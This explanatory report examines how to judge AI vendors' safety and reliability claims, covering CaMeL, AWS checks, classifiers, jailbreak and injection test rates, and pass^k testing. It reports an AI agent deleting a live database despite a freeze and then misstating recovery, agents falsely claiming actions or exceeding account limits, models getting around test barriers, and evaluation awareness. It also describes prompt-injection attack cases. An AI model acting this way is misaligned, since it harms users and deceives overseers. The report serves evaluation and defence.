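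OpenAI has also softened its wording. In February 2026, it described the setting as "deterministically preventing outbound network requests" that could carry data to an attacker, quoted in Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The current help page replaces "deterministically preventing" with "limiting". This doesn't prove that the mechanism changed, and "limiting" fits a product in which administrators can reopen apps. An observer should still record the date of the wording being tested.

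### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading the data

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to secure assistants that need tools to do their work, such as sending emails or making payments. Its guiding principle is that once a model has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful consequences. In the simplest design, the model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. This would suit a help desk that only sends people links to their latest order or password settings.

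Their most elaborate design has the model write a program before it reads any outside text. They credit it to CaMeL, a system that Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain its parts and give a short example, in which an assistant has to find Bob's email address in a message channel and tell him about a meeting. CaMeL handles the request like this:

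1. A planner model receives the user's request and no outside text. It writes a program with three steps: read the channel, extract Bob's address, send him the message.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter passes the channel's messages to a second, quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
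4. The interpreter stores the address with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. The planner never sees the address.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in code examines the tool, the values going into it and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

Suppose someone posts a message in the channel telling the assistant to email them the company's customer list. The quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tools, and the interpreter runs only the three steps that the planner wrote. The attacker can still get the quarantined model to return a false address for Bob. The assistant would then send the meeting notice to the attacker, unless a policy forbids messages to addresses that came from an untrusted source.

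*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states that the assistant's tool calls are guaranteed to stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which branch of the plan the interpreter follows, if the planner wrote more than one, but it cannot add a branch. Protection for the data inside the calls depends on the policies the company writes.

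This is a strong guarantee against strangers, but it doesn't guarantee that the assistant will follow the company's rules. The planner is a language model and may write a poor plan, or a different plan each time. CaMeL also treats the user as trusted. In the refund shop, the dishonest customer is the user, so separating the plan from outside text doesn't stop them. The shop still needs its limit in the payment software.

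CaMeL's policies are also limited because each one judges a single tool call. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of a security team's rule that every incident must have a ticket, which somebody must resolve or escalate before the assistant finishes. No single call breaks this rule, because the violation is a missing step. Their extension maps the possible paths through the planner's program and checks the rule on all of them before any tool runs. Its analysis of loops is conservative, so it may reject some safe plans.

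The protection reduces the number of tasks that assistants complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 tasks in which a coordinating assistant delegated work to four specialized ones. Running each assistant under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This is partly because the planner has to write code for handling a tool's output before it has seen any. The researchers set no security policies, and a company that adds them will block some further calls.

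A test of CaMeL on a different set of tasks used 949 attacks per model. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% succeeded with it. All the remaining successes came from one assistant passing untrusted text to another as an instruction, so a company that runs several assistants together cannot assume the whole system is safe because each assistant is.

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this test without CaMeL. The researchers caution that stronger attacks might succeed, and that other teams have broken every leading model they tested. A company with such a model could report zero successful attacks, as could a company with CaMeL, but the model's result covers only the attacks tested. CaMeL's guarantee for a single assistant also covers injected instructions that nobody has written yet, because it comes from how the software connects its parts.

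Enforcing rules in code reduces performance more for assistants that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a planner writes out every branch of the plan in advance, without seeing the screen. Leading models kept at most 57% of their usual performance under this design. It fixed which actions could run, but a deceptive page could still influence where the assistant clicked. A company that claims this kind of protection for a general-purpose assistant should therefore be able to say which tasks the assistant can no longer do.

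### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

CaMeL controls actions. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks address a harder target, the truth of what an assistant writes, by comparing its answers with a company's written policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how the service works:

1. A language model translates the policy document into logical rules and a list of variables. People can inspect and correct the result.
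2. When the assistant answers a question, several language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion that use those variables.
3. Software compares the translations. By default, all three must agree.
4. A solver, a program that works out whether logical statements can be true together, checks the conclusion against the rules. "Valid" means that the conclusion must follow, "invalid" that it contradicts the rules, and "satisfiable" that it could be true or false.

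The researchers' example is a park that charges $50, or 75% of that in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and there is a 10% tax. A senior with $35.40 asks whether they can visit in the low season, and a chatbot wrongly says no. Paying only in cash would be too expensive, since $37.50 less 40% is $22.50, the fee makes it $32.50, and tax brings the total to $35.75. But the park also sells $1 credits for 60 cents. Using them caps the discount at 25%, which raises the price to $38.125, including the fee but not tax. The visitor can cover $15 of this with credits that cost $9 and pay the remaining $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, six cents under budget. The solver found this option and returned "satisfiable", while two Claude models asked to judge the chatbot's answer wrongly accepted it.

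The translation is the weak point because models do it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of research on checking AI assistants, reports that models translating ordinary language into a widely used logic produced well-formed statements more than 90% of the time. The share with the right meaning ranged from 44.4% to 86.11%, depending on how the researchers dealt with ambiguity. These figures come from systems other than AWS's, which repeats the translation to try to catch such errors. But if all the translations contain the same mistake, the solver will produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

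AWS has advertised a figure of "up to 99%" since 2025, and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) describes it as "accuracy in detecting correct responses". The announcements don't define the figure, but it most likely refers to a measure that An and colleagues call soundness. Soundness is 1 minus the share of all decisions that are wrong "valid" verdicts, and those decisions include every answer that the service declined to approve. A reader would probably take AWS's description to mean that the service recognizes 99 of every 100 correct answers, but soundness doesn't measure that.

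They tested the service on 1,689 statements, of which 1,131 were correct. The first two rows below come from their results, and the last two are invented checkers scored on the same statements:

| Checker | Correct statements approved, of 1,131 | Incorrect statements approved, of 558 | Soundness | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's checks, with three translations agreeing | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% |
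| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge | 400 | 35 | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Approves nothing | 0 | 0 | 100% | None to count |
| Approves everything | 1,131 | 558 | 67.0% | 67.0% |

The service detected 14.9% of the correct statements and classified 42.4% of all statements correctly, which is the usual meaning of accuracy. Soundness was the only measure in this test to reach 99%, and a checker that never approves anything gets a perfect score on it. A "valid" verdict was right 94.4% of the time, which also matters to a customer who sees one.

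AWS can reasonably defend the design, though not the advertisement. An and colleagues built the service for work in which approving an incorrect statement does far more harm than failing to approve a correct one, and it made 10 wrong approvals where Sonnet 4.5 made 35. The assistant can also use the feedback on an unapproved answer to write a better one. But in their own comparison, the service approved 317 correct statements and 27 incorrect ones without the repeated translation, so adding that step removed 17 wrong approvals and 148 right ones.

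AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* says that the service only reports its findings and does not block anything. If the customer's own software ignores an "invalid" verdict, the wrong answer goes out, so the customer has to write the code that blocks it. The service does not protect against prompt injection. A "valid" verdict covers only what the policy's variables capture. In AWS's example, a student claims the right to submit homework late because of a fake doctor's note. If the policy has no variable for whether the note is genuine, the service may find the claim valid. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) says that the quality of the results "depends on how well a policy is defined".

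### Rules that code cannot state

The fake doctor's note shows a limit of all these safeguards. Code can enforce a rule only if someone can express the rule in code and the software has the facts needed to apply it. Code can check an amount, who owns an account or where an email address came from, but not whether advice is suitable or customers are treated with respect. Salesforce likewise tells its architects to write a decision as logic if code can express it, and to leave judgment and interpretation to the model.

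David C's case for safeguards outside the model is therefore strongest for actions and weakest for conversation. He doesn't claim that they remove all the risk, and he tells organizations to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection. He also suggests that a language model may be a poor fit for a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. An observer can apply this by separating the promises that code can enforce, such as the shop's refund limit, from those that depend on the model, such as a promise that the assistant will explain its refusals honestly. Each kind of promise needs its own evidence.

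Turning a rule that requires judgment into a fixed rule can also make a product worse. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* recounts that the company's customer-service assistant began recommending competitors' software. Salesforce responded with the rule "Never mention another company's product." A program could enforce that with a list of names, but the assistant became useless to customers who wanted to connect Salesforce to other products they owned. The company replaced the rule with an instruction to act in the customer's best interest while keeping the identity of a Salesforce employee. The new instruction worked better, but a program can't enforce it with a list of names, so Salesforce now depends on the model to interpret it in each conversation.

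## Judging safeguards that depend on a model

Salesforce's instruction to act in the customer's best interest is one of many rules that only a model can apply at scale. In a harder case from OpenAI, someone cheerfully tells ChatGPT that they can drive around the clock because two nights without sleep have shown them they are invincible. The message contains no forbidden word, and a program that blocked every mention of driving or sleep would be useless. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) points out that an ordinary-looking request may mean something very different when earlier messages show signs of distress.

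The realistic alternatives to a probabilistic safeguard are to have people read every conversation or to leave the rule unapplied, so an observer shouldn't mark a company down just for relying on a model here. The observer should judge the safeguard by how often it fails, which depends on whether the company uses written instructions, trained refusals, classifiers or some combination.

### Written instructions

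Training makes a model likely to follow written instructions in its input, but the model may still take a forbidden action if the rest of the input makes that action more probable. An advantage of written instructions is that a company can rewrite a system prompt in minutes. Anthropic found weaknesses in some areas of child safety in Claude Mythos 5 and largely dealt with them by updating the system prompt on its website, claude.ai, while it worked on training later models. A company that builds a product on the same model with its own system prompt would have to add its own fix.

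In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was testing an assistant from Replit that writes and runs software. Fortune (2025) reported that he had declared a "code and action freeze", meant to prevent any change to live systems. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the assistant to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". The assistant still deleted a live database of records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Evidently no code behind the freeze could stop the deletion. Lemkin gave these instructions as a user, not through Replit's system prompt, but in both cases the model receives text that it may or may not follow.

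Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, though Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to permanent data loss. According to Fortune, whose account is more specific and probably more accurate, the assistant told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he then restored it himself.

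The assistant also wrote that it had "panicked". Reporters repeated this widely, but it is poor evidence of the cause, because the model generates explanations of its conduct the same way it generates any other text. Its statement about recovery was wrong. Anyone investigating a broken instruction should ask for the log of actions, not the assistant's account of them.

Masad announced three changes: automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better tools for restoring data, and a planning mode in which users can discuss a project without risk to the code. In a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he wrote that the separation was meant "to prevent this categorically". The word "categorically" is reasonable if the assistant cannot access the live database during development, which a reviewer could check. It would not be reasonable if Replit had instead offered a better-worded instruction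 as the remedy.

Instructions can still prevent many failures. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in simulated workplace software, with and without a written policy that tells the model when to get the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately treacherous but left a safe way to complete each one. These are some of the failure rates:

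| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

The policy eliminated about four-fifths of the older model's unauthorized transactions. The newer model behaved better without the policy than the older one did with it, which suggests that training had achieved much of what the policy did. But even GPT-6 Astra with the policy sometimes spent money without permission in tests that included the instruction to ask.

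The number of instructions also matters. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) tested five models with between 1 and 20 rules in the system prompt, and their pass rates fell towards zero as rules were added. Those models are old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current products. But some decline is expected even if adding rules doesn't make a model less likely to follow each one. If a model follows each of 20 rules 95% of the time and its lapses are independent, it follows all 20 only 36% of the time. A company that reports compliance with one rule should therefore test that rule inside the full system prompt that customers get.

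### Trained refusals

Developers train a model to refuse by rewarding it for declining certain requests. They cannot list in advance which other requests the model will treat as similar. The trained model still answers some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones.

A model can comply with malicious requests or refuse legitimate ones, and a developer can often reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 in cybersecurity tests of its coding assistant, but also refused more legitimate ones. An observer therefore needs both error rates to judge the safeguard.

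Refusals can also weaken during a conversation. OpenAI acknowledged this in August 2025, giving the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline at first, but after many messages it might give an answer that violates its safeguards.

A new version of a model may be a weaker safeguard than the one before it. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.1 Instant on a test of jailbreaks, which are messages written to get a model to help with requests it should refuse. On investigation, OpenAI found that some of the apparent failures were grading errors, but the rest appeared to be a real decline on requests about illicit activity. More recently, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw jailbreak resistance fall in its November models and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. OpenAI deserves credit for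 disclosing both declines.

### Classifiers and their thresholds

A classifier scores each message or reply for how likely it is to break a rule. Ordinary code blocks anything that scores above a threshold or sends it to a reviewer. The threshold check is deterministic, but the score comes from a model.

Suppose a classifier catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If 1 message in 1,000 is a violation, a million messages contain 1,000 violations and 999,000 harmless messages. The classifier catches 950 violations, misses 50 and raises 9,990 false alarms. Only 8.7% of its flags are correct, although "catches 95%" suggests that nearly all of them are.

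The company can move the threshold without changing the classifier. The middle row below is the example above, and the other two rows show invented results for a lower and a higher threshold:

| Threshold | Violations caught | Harmless messages flagged | Misses per million messages | False alarms per million messages | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 10 | 49,950 | 1.9% |
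| Middle | 95% | 1% | 50 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 200 | 999 | 44.5% |

Lowering the threshold from middle to low catches 40 more violations but adds almost 40,000 false alarms. That could be worthwhile if a missed violation might lead to a death and a false alarm only adds a hotline number to the reply. It would not be worthwhile for a shop whose classifier cuts customers off. A company that advertises its catch rate should also give the false alarm rate at the same threshold, because otherwise it could quote the best figure from each row.

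Overall accuracy is even less informative. The middle threshold gives 99.0% accuracy, while a classifier that never flags anything would reach 99.9%, because 999 in 1,000 messages are harmless.

OpenAI has described this problem in its own product. In August 2025 it wrote that ChatGPT had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier underestimated how severe the content was, and that OpenAI was adjusting the thresholds. Two months later, it said it has to tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations, and compared the task to testing for a rare disease. It estimated that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. At that rate, the classifier in the example would raise about 21 false alarms for every message it correctly flagged.

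False alarms mostly affect people whose legitimate work resembles misuse, such as security researchers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos. Offering two products is a sensible way to avoid applying one threshold to everyone, but a test of Fable's safeguards doesn't show how well Mythos's work.

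### When a second layer helps

Companies often answer doubts about one safeguard by pointing to the others. If a trained refusal misses 1% of violations and a classifier also misses 1%, the company may multiply the two and claim that only 0.01% get through. The correct calculation is

share missed by both = share missed by the first × share of those misses that the second also misses

The last term is 1% only if the misses are independent, meaning that a message that gets past the first safeguard is no more likely than any other violation to get past the second. If the second safeguard misses half of what the first one misses, 0.5% of violations get through, which is 50 times as many. For 10,000 violations, the two cases look like this:

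| | Independent misses | Overlapping misses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by the first safeguard | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by the second safeguard, tested alone | 100 | 100 |
| Missed by both | 1 | 50 |

A company that tests each safeguard alone gets the same two results in both columns, so separate miss rates cannot support the multiplication.

It is safer to assume that two safeguards that depend on models will miss some of the same harmful requests. Any model that judges text has trouble recognizing a harmful request in innocent language, and the two safeguards may share an underlying model or training examples. An attacker increases the overlap by trying many messages and keeping only those that pass both. It is better to pair a trained refusal with a check in the payment software, because clever wording has no effect on that check.

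Published tests occasionally show how much added safeguards reduce successful attacks. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which appear in the model's system card. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them, so the safeguards prevented only about a quarter of a persistent attacker's successes. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts without added safeguards, so the environment made far more difference than the safeguards did.

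A company that relies on layers should be able to supply:

- the second safeguard's miss rate on violations that got past the first, and the number of such violations
- the failure rate of the whole product with every safeguard on, when attackers can adapt to all of them together
- the models, training data and graders that the safeguards share
- the combined false alarm rate

A test of safeguards used in sequence needs many violations. If the first safeguard misses 1% of them, only about ten out of 1,000 reach the second, which is too few to measure how well it works. Adding safeguards can also increase false alarms. If either of two classifiers can block a message and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, together they block up to 2% of them.

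### Reading the published rates

Many published rates come from hostile testing, in which people or automated attackers try to make the model break a rule, study its replies and try again. The results depend on the attackers' skill, how many attempts they get and which safeguards are switched on. OpenAI ran its jailbreak tests of GPT-6 Astra on the model alone and notes that they measure only one layer. It also says that classifiers in the finished product make harmful help "much more difficult" to obtain. That claim is plausible, but it is not a measurement.

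The table below compares ChatGPT's default model after its October 2025 update with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. "Direct" attacks come from a user trying to override the company's instructions, and "indirect" attacks come in outside material. Gray Swan is an outside company that tests AI systems.

| Result | Test set | Unit | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2025: 91% compliant, up from 77% for the August version | More than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm | Response | Automated |
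| ChatGPT, 2025: 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o | Difficult conversations on the same subjects, 630 responses | Response | Psychiatrists and psychologists |
| ChatGPT, 2025: over 95% "reliability" | Long conversations selected because failure was likely | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra: resisted 99.99% of direct attacks | Attacks from GPT-Red, OpenAI's automated attacker | Not stated | Automated test, method not stated |
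| GPT-6 Astra: resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol | Attacks from GPT-Red | Each query to the model | Automated test, method not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra: attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 selected indirect attacks from Gray Swan | Scenario, with up to 15 attempts | Not stated |

The 2025 figures for ChatGPT in long conversations (over 95%) and in general (91%) come from different test sets. They can't show whether ChatGPT does better in long conversations, which would contradict OpenAI's warning two months earlier. To test that, OpenAI would need to run the same kind of request at several conversation lengths. It did publish a comparison over long conversations, in which the October model was safer than the earlier one and its safety held up better.

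The clinicians' results are a useful check on the automated grader because people with relevant training judged the answers. But they compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the automated score compares it with an earlier GPT-5, so neither result confirms the other. The clinicians also agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. A score of 91% therefore means 91% compliance with OpenAI's own definitions, and a psychiatrist could well reject some of the answers that passed.

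OpenAI's May 2026 update is harder to interpret because it doesn't give starting rates. It reports that safe responses in long conversations "improved by 50%" in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%, so readers can't work out how often the model still fails. The update also introduced short model-written notes that carry safety-relevant facts from one conversation to another. These notes scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so the new safeguard sometimes relies on inaccurate notes.

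Indirect attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 0.21% of the time in OpenAI's own test and 8.5% of the time in Gray Swan's. Part of the gap comes from the unit of measurement, since fifteen independent attempts at 0.21% each would succeed at least once about 3.1% of the time. The rest presumably reflects different attacks, and Gray Swan's succeeded more often even though that test ran with safeguards enabled. OpenAI also used GPT-Red to train the model, so its test may resemble the training. For the jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, and an observer should ask whether it did the same for prompt injection.

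Neither result measures the risk to an ordinary customer. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, which covers the previous generation, explains that such percentages describe attack attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach. That probability also depends on how often attackers try and what the assistant can access.

A company that advertises "GPT-6" should also say which GPT-6 model its customers use, because the models differ in how well they resist attacks. In October 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT's paying users GPT-6 Sol and its free users GPT-6 Luna. 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* reports that Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks and Luna 95.80%. Luna's failure rate of 4.20% is 20 times GPT-6 Astra's.

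Measuring a rate as high as 99.99% also requires a very accurate grader. If 10,000 attacks produce one real failure and the automated grader wrongly fails 0.1% of good responses, it would report about 11 failures. A grader that misses failures would make the model look better than it is. OpenAI could address this by having people review the flagged cases and a sample of the others, or by using tests in which code can check the outcome, such as whether an email left the outbox. Separately, Rabanser and colleagues, who also use a model to judge compliance, leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an assistant that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm the other 1% would still get a good average.

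Comparing results across documents is risky even when the test has the same name. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model meets a barrier, such as an "access denied" error, and should not try to get around it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 64% of the time according to the September document, but 34% according to the October figures that 鲍 reports. OpenAI revised some of these tests in between, which may explain the difference. In the October figures, GPT-6 Sol still failed 28% of the time and Luna 15.9%. OpenAI ran these tests without the controls that surround the finished product, and most of the situations were low-stakes. Even so, the results are far from the 99.99% for direct attacks, and a claim that a model "follows instructions" can refer to either test.

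A model may behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, Anthropic found internal signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. For Claude Opus 5.5, the figure was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how the behavior changed. If the model is more careful when it recognizes a test, the published failure rates are too low. Failure rates can also be too high. OpenAI found that its models sometimes mistook a test's barriers for prompt injection attacks, and a model that ignores a barrier for that reason might have respected a real one.

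## Measuring whether the assistant behaves the same way every time

A failure rate is an average over many attempts, so two assistants with the same rate can serve customers very differently. One may fail every time on the same few requests, while the other fails occasionally on all of them. A tester has to give each assistant the same task more than once to tell them apart.

Suppose the invented shop lets a journalist watch its assistant handle a request for a $500 refund. The assistant looks up the order, explains the $200 limit and passes the request to an employee. This shows a capability, something the assistant can do on at least some attempts. It is little evidence of reliability, which is how consistently the assistant does it across repeated attempts, rewordings and changed conditions. An assistant that handled such requests correctly one time in five could still get this one right,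 especially if the shop rehearsed first and chose the wording.

### pass@k and pass^k

Researchers often use two measures for this. For a given task, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts don't affect one another, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For an assistant with a 60% chance of success per attempt, pass@8 is 1 − 0.4⁸, or 99.9%, and pass^8 is 0.6⁸, or 1.7%. Pass@8 is a fair measure when somebody can check several attempts and keep the best, as a programmer can with code that has automatic tests. It is misleading for refunds, because the shop pays out on the first attempt.

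*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests how reliably assistants serve customers. One model plays the customer and another plays the assistant, which has tools and a written policy. Software then compares the company's database at the end of the conversation with the correct final state. The paper introduced pass^k, the chance that an assistant completes the same task in all k attempts. GPT-4o, one of the best models at the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its chance of completing a retail task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%.

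The figure of 1.7% assumes that every task is equally difficult. These three invented assistants all succeed on 60% of attempts:

| Chance of success on each task | Average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 60% | 99.9% | 1.7% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 20% on the other half | 60% | 91.6% | 50.0% |
| 100% on six tasks in ten, 0% on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A company that knew only the average would calculate 0.6⁸ and report 1.7% for all three. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) therefore advises calculating either measure separately for each task and then averaging. An observer should ask for each task's results, since nobody can recover them from the average.

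Testers never know p exactly, so they estimate it from a limited number of runs. If a task succeeds in c of n runs, the standard estimate of pass^k is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With 6 successes in 10 runs, pass^3 is 20 ÷ 120, or 16.7%. Cubing the success rate (0.6³) gives 21.6%. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this shortcut is too high on average because it can count the same successful run more than once. For the same 10 runs, 4 of the 120 possible sets of three contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 4 ÷ 120, or 96.7%.

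### Results for late-2026 models

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave 18 models 507 tasks from five businesses: a retailer, a travel company, a car insurer, and the internal support desks of a bank and a consulting firm. Each model attempted each task 20 times. An attempt passed only if the business's records ended up with all the required changes and no others, and for 30 of the tasks the final message also had to meet certain conditions. These are the results for six of the models:

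| Model | Average success | Tasks passed on all 20 attempts | Passed on some | Passed on none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3 have almost the same average, but Astra passed 231 tasks on every attempt, more than three times as many as Kimi K3. Kimi K3 passed 476 tasks at least once, more than any other model, so its developer could truthfully say that it can do 94% of the tasks. A business that needs the same result every time would do better with Astra on the 231 tasks, and would soon learn not to use it for the 147 it never passed.

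The counts in the table are stricter than most of the pass^20 figures that Li and colleagues publish. They used the shortcut, which scores a task with 19 successes in 20 at 36% instead of zero, because it separates the models better on difficult tasks. The shortcut raises GPT-5.4's result from 25.2% to 30.6% and Kimi K3's from 13.4% to 17.6%. Their figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.5%, matches the strict count, so comparing the published percentages puts Opus 5 at a slight disadvantage.

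Results also differ by type of work. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 68.6% of retail attempts and 8.3% of car insurance attempts. A company that tested its assistant on one kind of request therefore has little basis for a claim about another. Repeating one task 20 times improves the evidence only about that task.

### How to run the test

The tester first writes a list of tasks and the correct outcome of each. For the shop, one task might be a customer who asks for $250 back on a $250 order, where the correct outcome is no payment above $200 without an employee's approval. The tester then varies one thing at a time:

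1. Repeat each request word for word in a new conversation. Restore the customer's account and order history between runs, because a refund paid in the first run changes what the assistant should do in the second.
2. Reword the request without changing its meaning. "I would like a refund for this order" might become "refund pls, order never worked". A second person should confirm that the correct outcome is still the same.
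3. Vary the tools and data. Make the order lookup time out once, write dates in a different format, or rename a field in the order record.
4. Lengthen the conversation. Make the same request in the first message, after ten messages and after forty.
5. Record every tool the assistant calls, what the tool returns and how the account looks afterwards, as well as the final message.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that runs each task five times under identical settings and flags any task whose result changes between pass, partial pass and fail. The method discards runs that failed for technical reasons, such as exhausted credit, which makes sense for comparing models. But a customer whose refund never arrives is affected whether the model or the server failed, so a tester judging a company's claim should count those runs and report them separately. Li and colleagues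 counted them as failures.

If a model plays the customer, the customer's replies will vary too. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 replies from their simulated customers, and the check flagged 6.3% for contradicting the facts of the task or adding something important to them. The true share is probably lower, because two people who reviewed 60 of the flagged replies agreed with only about half the flags. Even so, some of the variation a tester blames on the assistant may come from the simulated customer. A fixed script avoids this in short conversations, but in longer ones the assistant may ask a question the script doesn't answer.

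Recording actions takes more work than saving the final messages, but the messages alone would mislead the tester. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models. In 80.9% of them, the assistant had changed at least one record and closed the conversation normally, so a tester who checked only those two things would have counted the attempt as complete. In 43.3% of the failures, software detected a change that should not have been made.

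Two of their examples show how this happens. In one, an employee of the bank asked for wider access to an internal system. The tool returned an error because the employee already had an account, but the assistant replied, "I've updated your access accordingly." In the other, a customer of the insurer wanted more time to pay. The assistant looked up her history, which listed two payment arrangements in the past year, the most her type of account allowed. It granted a third and told her she now had three. Every tool call in that conversation worked, and the customer got what she wanted, so she would have had no reason to complain.

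The fourth step has the least published evidence. Rabanser and colleagues point out that Microsoft limited the length of conversations with its Bing chatbot in 2023, after long ones produced invented facts and hostile replies. But they did not test different conversation lengths, and they leave that to future research.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues ran most of the other steps on a larger scale. They took their approach from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which a failure can kill people, and divided reliability into four dimensions:

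| Dimension | What they measured | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task have the same outcome, follow the same steps and use similar resources | For outcomes, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks |
| Robustness | Whether performance holds up under technical faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Success rate under the changed conditions ÷ normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 |
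| Predictability | Whether the assistant's stated confidence matches its results | 1 − the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | How often the assistant breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity in those tasks) |

They leave safety out of their overall score, which averages the other three scores. Suppose an assistant scores 0.80 on each of those and causes the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks. Its safety score would be 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. Including it would raise the overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85, so they report safety separately and treat it as a hard limit.

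Some of the other formulas also need care. With only five runs per task, an assistant that succeeds half the time by chance would get an average consistency score of 0.2, not 0, because all or most of the runs on some tasks will have the same result by luck. The robustness formula compares only total passes, so if rewording makes an assistant fail ten tasks it used to pass and pass ten it used to fail, it still gets a perfect score of 1, even though the results of 20 tasks changed. Comparing the runs task by task would reveal the change.

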